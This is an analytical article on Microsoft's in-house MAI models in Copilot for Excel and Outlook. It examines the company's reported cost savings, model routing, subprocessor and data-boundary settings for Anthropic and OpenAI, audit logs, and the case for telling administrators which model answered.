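On Microsoft's July 29 earnings call, Nadella said the model in Excel was MAI-Code-1-Flash, the smaller of the two plausible models. This answered one of the main questions left by Bloomberg's report. Nadella was simplifying slightly, because the Excel version had been trained further on spreadsheets.

A statement on an earnings call is somewhat stronger confirmation than a blog post, because shareholders can sue a company that misleads them about its business. But his claim about the model's quality was no easier to check than Microsoft AI's.

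He and Suleyman were more specific about savings in other products. The table combines their figures from that day.

| Product | MAI model | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint images | MAI-Image-2.5 or its Flash version | Up to 84% lower GPU costs | OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 |
| Dynamics 365 call-center software | MAI-Voice-2-Flash | Up to 89% lower GPU costs | Not stated |
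| OneDrive image editing | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | Up to 2.5 times the token efficiency | Not stated |
| GitHub Copilot | MAI-Code-1-Flash | 10% lower median token use | GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| MDASH, a security system | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, with GPT-5.4 for the hardest tasks | Half the cost | Anthropic's Mythos |
| Excel | MAI-Code-1-Flash with further training | "Significantly lower cost," no number | GPT-5.6 |
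| Outlook | None named | None | None |

The 84% and 89% figures are for images and speech, not for Excel or Outlook. At 84%, the computing that used to produce 100 images could now produce up to 625. At 89%, the computing that used to produce 100 units of speech could now produce up to about 909. Both figures are best cases, since Suleyman wrote "up to" before each, though Nadella left those words out for the 89%. They also credited different image models with the saving in PowerPoint. Nadella named MAI-Image-2.5, and Suleyman named the cheaper Flash version.

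GitHub Copilot is the closest comparison to Excel because Microsoft developed the Excel model from the same coding model. Copilot's 10% figure is much smaller, but it measures tokens, not cost, and the competing models were also small. It therefore doesn't show how much Microsoft saves by replacing a large model with a small one.

### The October earnings call

Nadella gave several new figures for MAI models on a call on October 28, but none for Excel or Outlook. According to a transcript of the call, *Microsoft Corporation* (2026), MAI-Cyber was handling more than 40% of the scans in one of Microsoft's AI code scanners, at an 18% lower cost per scan. The MAI coding model had 3 million users in GitHub Copilot in the previous month. Microsoft said in July that GitHub Copilot had 50 million users in total, so roughly 6% of those users had used the model, if both figures count users the same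 way.

The scanner figures give the share of the work that a MAI model does and the saving on each task, and Microsoft could publish the same for Excel. They are also a reason for caution about the July claims. Microsoft said then that its security system cost half as much as Mythos, but the October saving was only 18%. The two figures may cover different software, and Nadella did not explain what the 18% was measured against. Still, savings in daily use can be much smaller than those in a benchmark comparison.

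Nadella also said that 90% of Copilot queries used auto mode, which gives Microsoft a lot of control over how many queries go to its own models. The figure doesn't show what share of queries MAI models answered, because auto mode can also choose models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Microsoft also announced that day that it was making Copilot Fusion broadly available. Fusion, which combines several models for software development, is part of GitHub Copilot, though the announcement could easily be mistaken for news about Office. Nadella said that Fusion delivered frontier-level quality up to 40% faster and at up to 77% lower cost. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* noted that he gave slightly different figures later in the call, 45% faster and 75% cheaper, when he discussed a coding benchmark on which Fusion had ranked second or third.

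Nadella presented Fusion as a way to make OpenAI and Anthropic compete for every task, which suggests Microsoft still wanted to use both suppliers rather than replace them. He said a customer might start with a frontier model, move to a MAI model to save money, and return to a frontier model for a few months when a better one came out. If Microsoft treats Excel the same way, the MAI share of prompts there could fall as well as rise.

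Nadella's goal was for MAI models to match leading models within three to six months of the leading models' release. So he was planning for Microsoft to stay slightly behind the best models and compete on cost. Such models may be good enough for routine spreadsheet work. His plan is consistent with Bloomberg's cautious description of progress towards competitive models.

Bloomberg's claim about Teams had not clearly come true by then. Suleyman in July and Nadella in October both said that Dragon Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for doctors, uses the MAI transcription model, but neither said that Teams does. Nadella did mention Teams in October when he discussed Maia 200, one of Microsoft's own chips. Microsoft can also run other companies' models on that chip, so its use in Teams does not show that Teams used a MAI model.

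### The models announced at Ignite

Microsoft announced seven more MAI models on November 17 at Ignite, its annual conference for business customers and IT staff. Microsoft AI again promoted them mainly on price:

- MAI Code 2 reached 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price.
- MAI Code 2 Flash matched GPT-6 Luna at 65% of the price and cost a fifth as much as Claude Haiku 5.5.
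- MAI Cyber 2 Flash did better than GPT-6 Astra on a security benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task.

These comparisons cover programming and security, so Excel users can't judge from them how well a newer model would handle a workbook. MAI Code 2 Flash would be a natural starting point for the next Excel model, since Microsoft built the current one from its predecessor, but the company would probably have to repeat the spreadsheet training.

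How much Microsoft saves depends on which supplier's model it replaces. If MAI Code 2 costs 40% as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and 5% as much as Opus 5.5, then Opus costs eight times as much as Sol by the same measure, and replacing Opus would save far more per task. However, these figures compare the prices customers pay, not Microsoft's own costs.

### MAI's share and the Anthropic bill

No later figure for the MAI share of Copilot prompts or tokens appears to have been published, and the total number of prompts is still unknown. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, noted that Microsoft gave no new Copilot user numbers in October but reported growth, including a rise of nearly 50% in daily users over the quarter. If prompts grew at the same rate, MAI models would have had to answer nearly 50% more prompts to keep the same share. If they had answered only as many as before, their share would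 have fallen by about a third.

Microsoft also has not said that its spending on Anthropic's models for Copilot has fallen. The Information's estimates were about four times as high in October as in January, which suggests that this spending rose. The only reported cut was to the separate budget for Microsoft's own employees.

The MAI models may have reduced what Microsoft paid Anthropic, but not by enough to stop the bill from growing. Microsoft's accounts don't show how much the models saved, if anything. On the October call, chief financial officer Amy Hood said that improvements in the profit margins of individual cloud products came mainly from Azure, and she gave no separate figure for Copilot or for the effect of using MAI models.

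## Could users and administrators tell which model answered?

In July, Office Watch complained that Microsoft had changed the AI behind the Copilot button without telling anyone, and argued that "paying customers are entitled to know" what produces their answers. The complaint was largely fair, because users had no documented way to see that a MAI model had answered them, and administrators had no documented setting to turn MAI models off. Administrators may be able to find the model's name in their audit records, but nobody appears to have published a test of this.

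### What Excel and Outlook users could see

Excel's model menu in July offered GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Auto, the default. Auto was probably also sending prompts to a MAI model, but people had assumed it picked one of the listed models, as Office Watch pointed out. Microsoft's help page *Copilot in Excel tips* mentions only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A user's choice of model lasts until they close Excel or end the session, after which Copilot returns to the default. Someone who wants the same model for a weekly report therefore has to select it every week.

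Choosing a named model in Excel should keep MAI out, so Office Watch overstated the problem when it also wrote that users had no setting to avoid MAI models. The same article recommended choosing a named model for important or repeated work. But that doesn't guarantee consistent results for long, because the GPT and Claude versions on Excel's menu in January were both gone by July. Heavy users can also reach limits on the premium models, according to Office Watch's *GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Copilot* (2026). They get a warning as they approach the limit, and one way to keep working is to switch to Auto.

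Outlook users had no menu for choosing a model, so if a MAI model was summarizing their email, they could neither see that nor switch to another. In June, the IT help pages of the University of Alabama at Birmingham listed Outlook as "Automatic only." When Microsoft added OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol to Copilot in November, its announcement, *Available today* (2026), listed Excel, PowerPoint and Word but not Outlook.

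In its instructions for administrators, Microsoft said that Copilot would show on screen when it was using Anthropic's Claude models. Microsoft doesn't appear to have promised the same for its MAI models, so an answer without a Claude label could have come from OpenAI's models or Microsoft's own.

### Where Microsoft mentioned its own models

Microsoft AI disclosed the Excel model in its July 23 blog post, when the model was already live. People who follow AI news might have seen the post. Administrators who rely on Microsoft's notices about Office probably didn't learn of the model that way, because Microsoft appears not to have issued any notice about MAI models in Excel or Outlook.

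Two months later, in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Adds New AI Models and Auto-Routing*, the blogger rquickenden (2026) summarized a Microsoft announcement about new models in Copilot and added that Microsoft's own models were "coming soon." This is odd, because a MAI model was already answering Excel prompts. The phrase may have meant that users would soon be able to choose a MAI model by name. If so, that had not happened by November 17, when Spataro (2026) wrote in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, on Microsoft's Copilot blog, that employees could manually select models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

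Microsoft gave administrators much fuller notice when it brought Claude to Word. On April 30, it told them when the change would arrive, who would have it by default and how to turn it off (Microsoft, 2026). It also answered standard compliance questions, including whether the change altered how Microsoft processed customer data and whether it introduced or modified AI that works with that data. Using a MAI model in Excel would arguably have counted as introducing or modifying such AI.

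### Controls for outside suppliers

The difference is mostly because Anthropic is a subprocessor, an outside company that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf. Microsoft publishes a list of its subprocessors, and customers can subscribe to updates.

Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor for Copilot on January 7, 2026. Microsoft's data protection terms now cover Anthropic's models, but customers' data still leaves Microsoft's cloud. The analyst Berry (2026), in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude*, found that the data goes to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centers, mostly in the United States. Administrators can turn Anthropic off for everyone. In late April, Microsoft also began letting them limit it to particular users or groups.

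In the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association countries, the main Anthropic switch is off by default because Anthropic's processing falls outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in the region. But Microsoft added a separate setting there for Claude in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. It is on by default for organizations that joined after March 25, 2026, while the default for older customers varies. Some of them received a notice, reproduced in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, that the setting would be on unless they changed it and that processing outside the boundary would begin on May 4. A European administrator could therefore have left the main switch off while Claude still processed the company's spreadsheets.

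Microsoft used to run all of Copilot's OpenAI models itself, on Azure. On July 9, the same week as Bloomberg's report, Microsoft (2026) told administrators that OpenAI could now also run models for Copilot on its own infrastructure, starting with GPT-5.6. A new setting for this was off at first, then turned on automatically on July 24 unless an administrator had selected "No users." Even with "No users" selected, Copilot can still use the OpenAI models that Microsoft runs.

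Who processes the data matters to some regulated customers even when the model is identical. In *OpenAI as a Copilot Subprocessor*, a post for a company that tracks Microsoft 365 changes, Jain (2026) reports that OpenAI's own infrastructure lacks several certifications. They include FedRAMP High, a security authorization for US government work, and an attestation for PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard. Yet in August, Berry (2026), in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile*, found it unclear how the model menu would distinguish the two versions, so a model's name may not tell users who is processing their data.

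Microsoft followed the same pattern in September when it added SpaceXAI's Grok models for customers in its early-access program. *Microsoft 365 Copilot adds SpaceXAI Grok models for Word, Excel, PowerPoint* (Shintaku, 2026) describes a similar subprocessor switch that is off by default.

| Models in Copilot | Who runs them | Subprocessor status | Administrator's switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | Since January 7, 2026 | Yes, on by default in most regions |
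| OpenAI's models on its own infrastructure | OpenAI | Listed since June 23, 2026 | Yes, on since July 24 for eligible customers |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Not needed | Not covered by the OpenAI switch |
| MAI models | Microsoft | Probably not needed | None documented |

### Why MAI models may not need a switch

Each of these switches decides whether an outside company may receive a customer's data. If Microsoft both builds and runs a MAI model, using it doesn't send the data to another outside company. The customer has already agreed to let Microsoft process its emails and workbooks, and the same contract applies whichever of its own models Microsoft uses.

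Microsoft's guide to the types of AI models it uses has a category for models that Microsoft hosts and operates itself, such as OpenAI's models on Azure and Black Forest Labs' FLUX image models. Microsoft's own data protection terms cover these models, and Microsoft says that "Data does not leave Microsoft." The guide doesn't name MAI models, but they fit the description.

Moving a prompt from Claude to a MAI model therefore probably improves data protection. Jersey Finance's *Anthropic Comes to Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the example of a British legal team that may send draft contracts outside the EU Data Boundary when it uses Claude to analyze them. A model on Microsoft's own servers would at least keep the contracts with Microsoft. The guide doesn't specify the country where a MAI model would process them, so a firm with strict rules about location would still have to ask.

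An administrator who doubts that a small model can handle the company's forecasts has no documented way to exclude it for all employees. Turning off the outside suppliers could increase the small model's use, because Auto would have fewer models to choose from.

### What the audit log might reveal

Administrators may be able to learn more from Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, which keeps records of Copilot use. Microsoft's guide to searching those records lists the model's name, version and provider among their contents. Its technical description of the records, *Copilot interaction events overview*, has a field for each and covers both Excel and Outlook. If Microsoft fills in these fields when Auto chooses the model, an administrator could send a test prompt in Excel and then look up which model answered. A large company could also calculate what share of its own Excel prompts went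 to MAI models.

In one of Microsoft's sample records, from Word, the model details are empty. In another, from Bing, they consist only of the name "DEEP_LEO," with no provider or version, which would mean nothing to most administrators. Both records date from December 2023, so current ones may be more complete. However, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) reported that audit detail was lacking when Researcher used Anthropic's models, so the problem persisted in newer features.

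### A weekly report that changes

Suppose an assistant opens a new sales file every Monday and asks Copilot for "total sales by store." One store has sales of $500, $300 and $200 and a refund of $100, entered as −100. One model adds up all four rows and gives $900. Another leaves out the refund, because a refund isn't a sale, and gives $1,000.

Either answer is defensible. But if Microsoft changes the model between two weeks with identical figures, the report shows an 11% rise in sales that never happened. The manager might order more stock in response, and nothing on the screen would show that the method had changed. This could happen even if the new model were no worse than the old one.

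The assistant could investigate by rerunning the request on last week's file. If Copilot now gives $1,000 for that file too, the difference comes from the method, not the sales. That wouldn't prove Microsoft had replaced the model, since the same model can interpret a vague request differently at different times. Knowing which model answered each week would make the cause much easier to find.

A more precise request, such as "total sales minus refunds," would prevent most of the trouble. Keeping the first week's formula and pasting new data into the sheet would too, because the formula calculates the same way whichever model wrote it. Microsoft (2026) announced in its November 4 release notes that Copilot's replies in Excel now link to the parts of the workbook it changed, which makes formulas easier to check.

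### The case for silence

Most people who ask for a chart want a good one and don't care which model draws it. Chris Menard Training's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Model Picker Changed* made this point in July, after Copilot Chat replaced GPT version names with options such as "Quick Response" and "Think Deeper." It argued that most users don't know how the versions differ and care more about fast or detailed answers. Office Watch was still worried about hidden MAI models in October, but advised readers to leave Copilot on Auto for routine tasks.

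Models also change so often that administrators could start ignoring notices about them. Microsoft added new OpenAI models to Copilot twice in September and again in November. Its Copilot release notes were already about 120,000 words long, enough that many administrators would miss one more line about a model.

Almost a year before Bloomberg's report, Microsoft employee tannerbriggs (2025) wrote in *Understanding foundation model changes in Microsoft 365 Copilot* that model updates don't affect how Microsoft handles data or any of a customer's settings. Microsoft therefore tells customers they don't need to do anything and advises against a new risk assessment. The company also disclosed in the post that Copilot might route prompts to different models depending on the task's complexity.

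That argument works well for data protection but less well for accuracy. The post described updates that improve reasoning and speed. Replacing a large model with a much smaller one to save money is a different kind of change, even if the small model does well on common tasks. The post also assumed that Microsoft ran every OpenAI model in Copilot, which is no longer true.

### The case for notice

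Some organizations' own rules require them to review any change of model. tannerbriggs acknowledged this and offered them documents and support through Microsoft's account teams, but customers can ask for that help only if they know the model has changed.

A finance department might test Copilot on twenty old reports before letting staff use it for new ones. If Microsoft then changes the model, those results may no longer apply. Office Watch recommended testing each Copilot feature separately because one feature can move to a new model while the rest of the program stays the same. Without notice of model changes, the department would have to repeat its tests on a schedule and hope to catch them. An auditor who asks how the company produced a figure may also want to know which model was involved.

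Microsoft's Excel team had accepted part of this argument in January, when tmobrien wrote that Excel would let people choose a model because "customers should have visibility and control." Adding MAI models to Auto but not to the menu is hard to reconcile with that statement.

Organizations have a stronger case than individual users for being told which model answered. Microsoft could address most of that case without asking anyone to choose a model, by reliably recording the model's name in the audit log and telling administrators when a new model starts answering prompts in a program. It already sends such notices for Claude, and notices for MAI models could be shorter because there would be no new subprocessor to explain.
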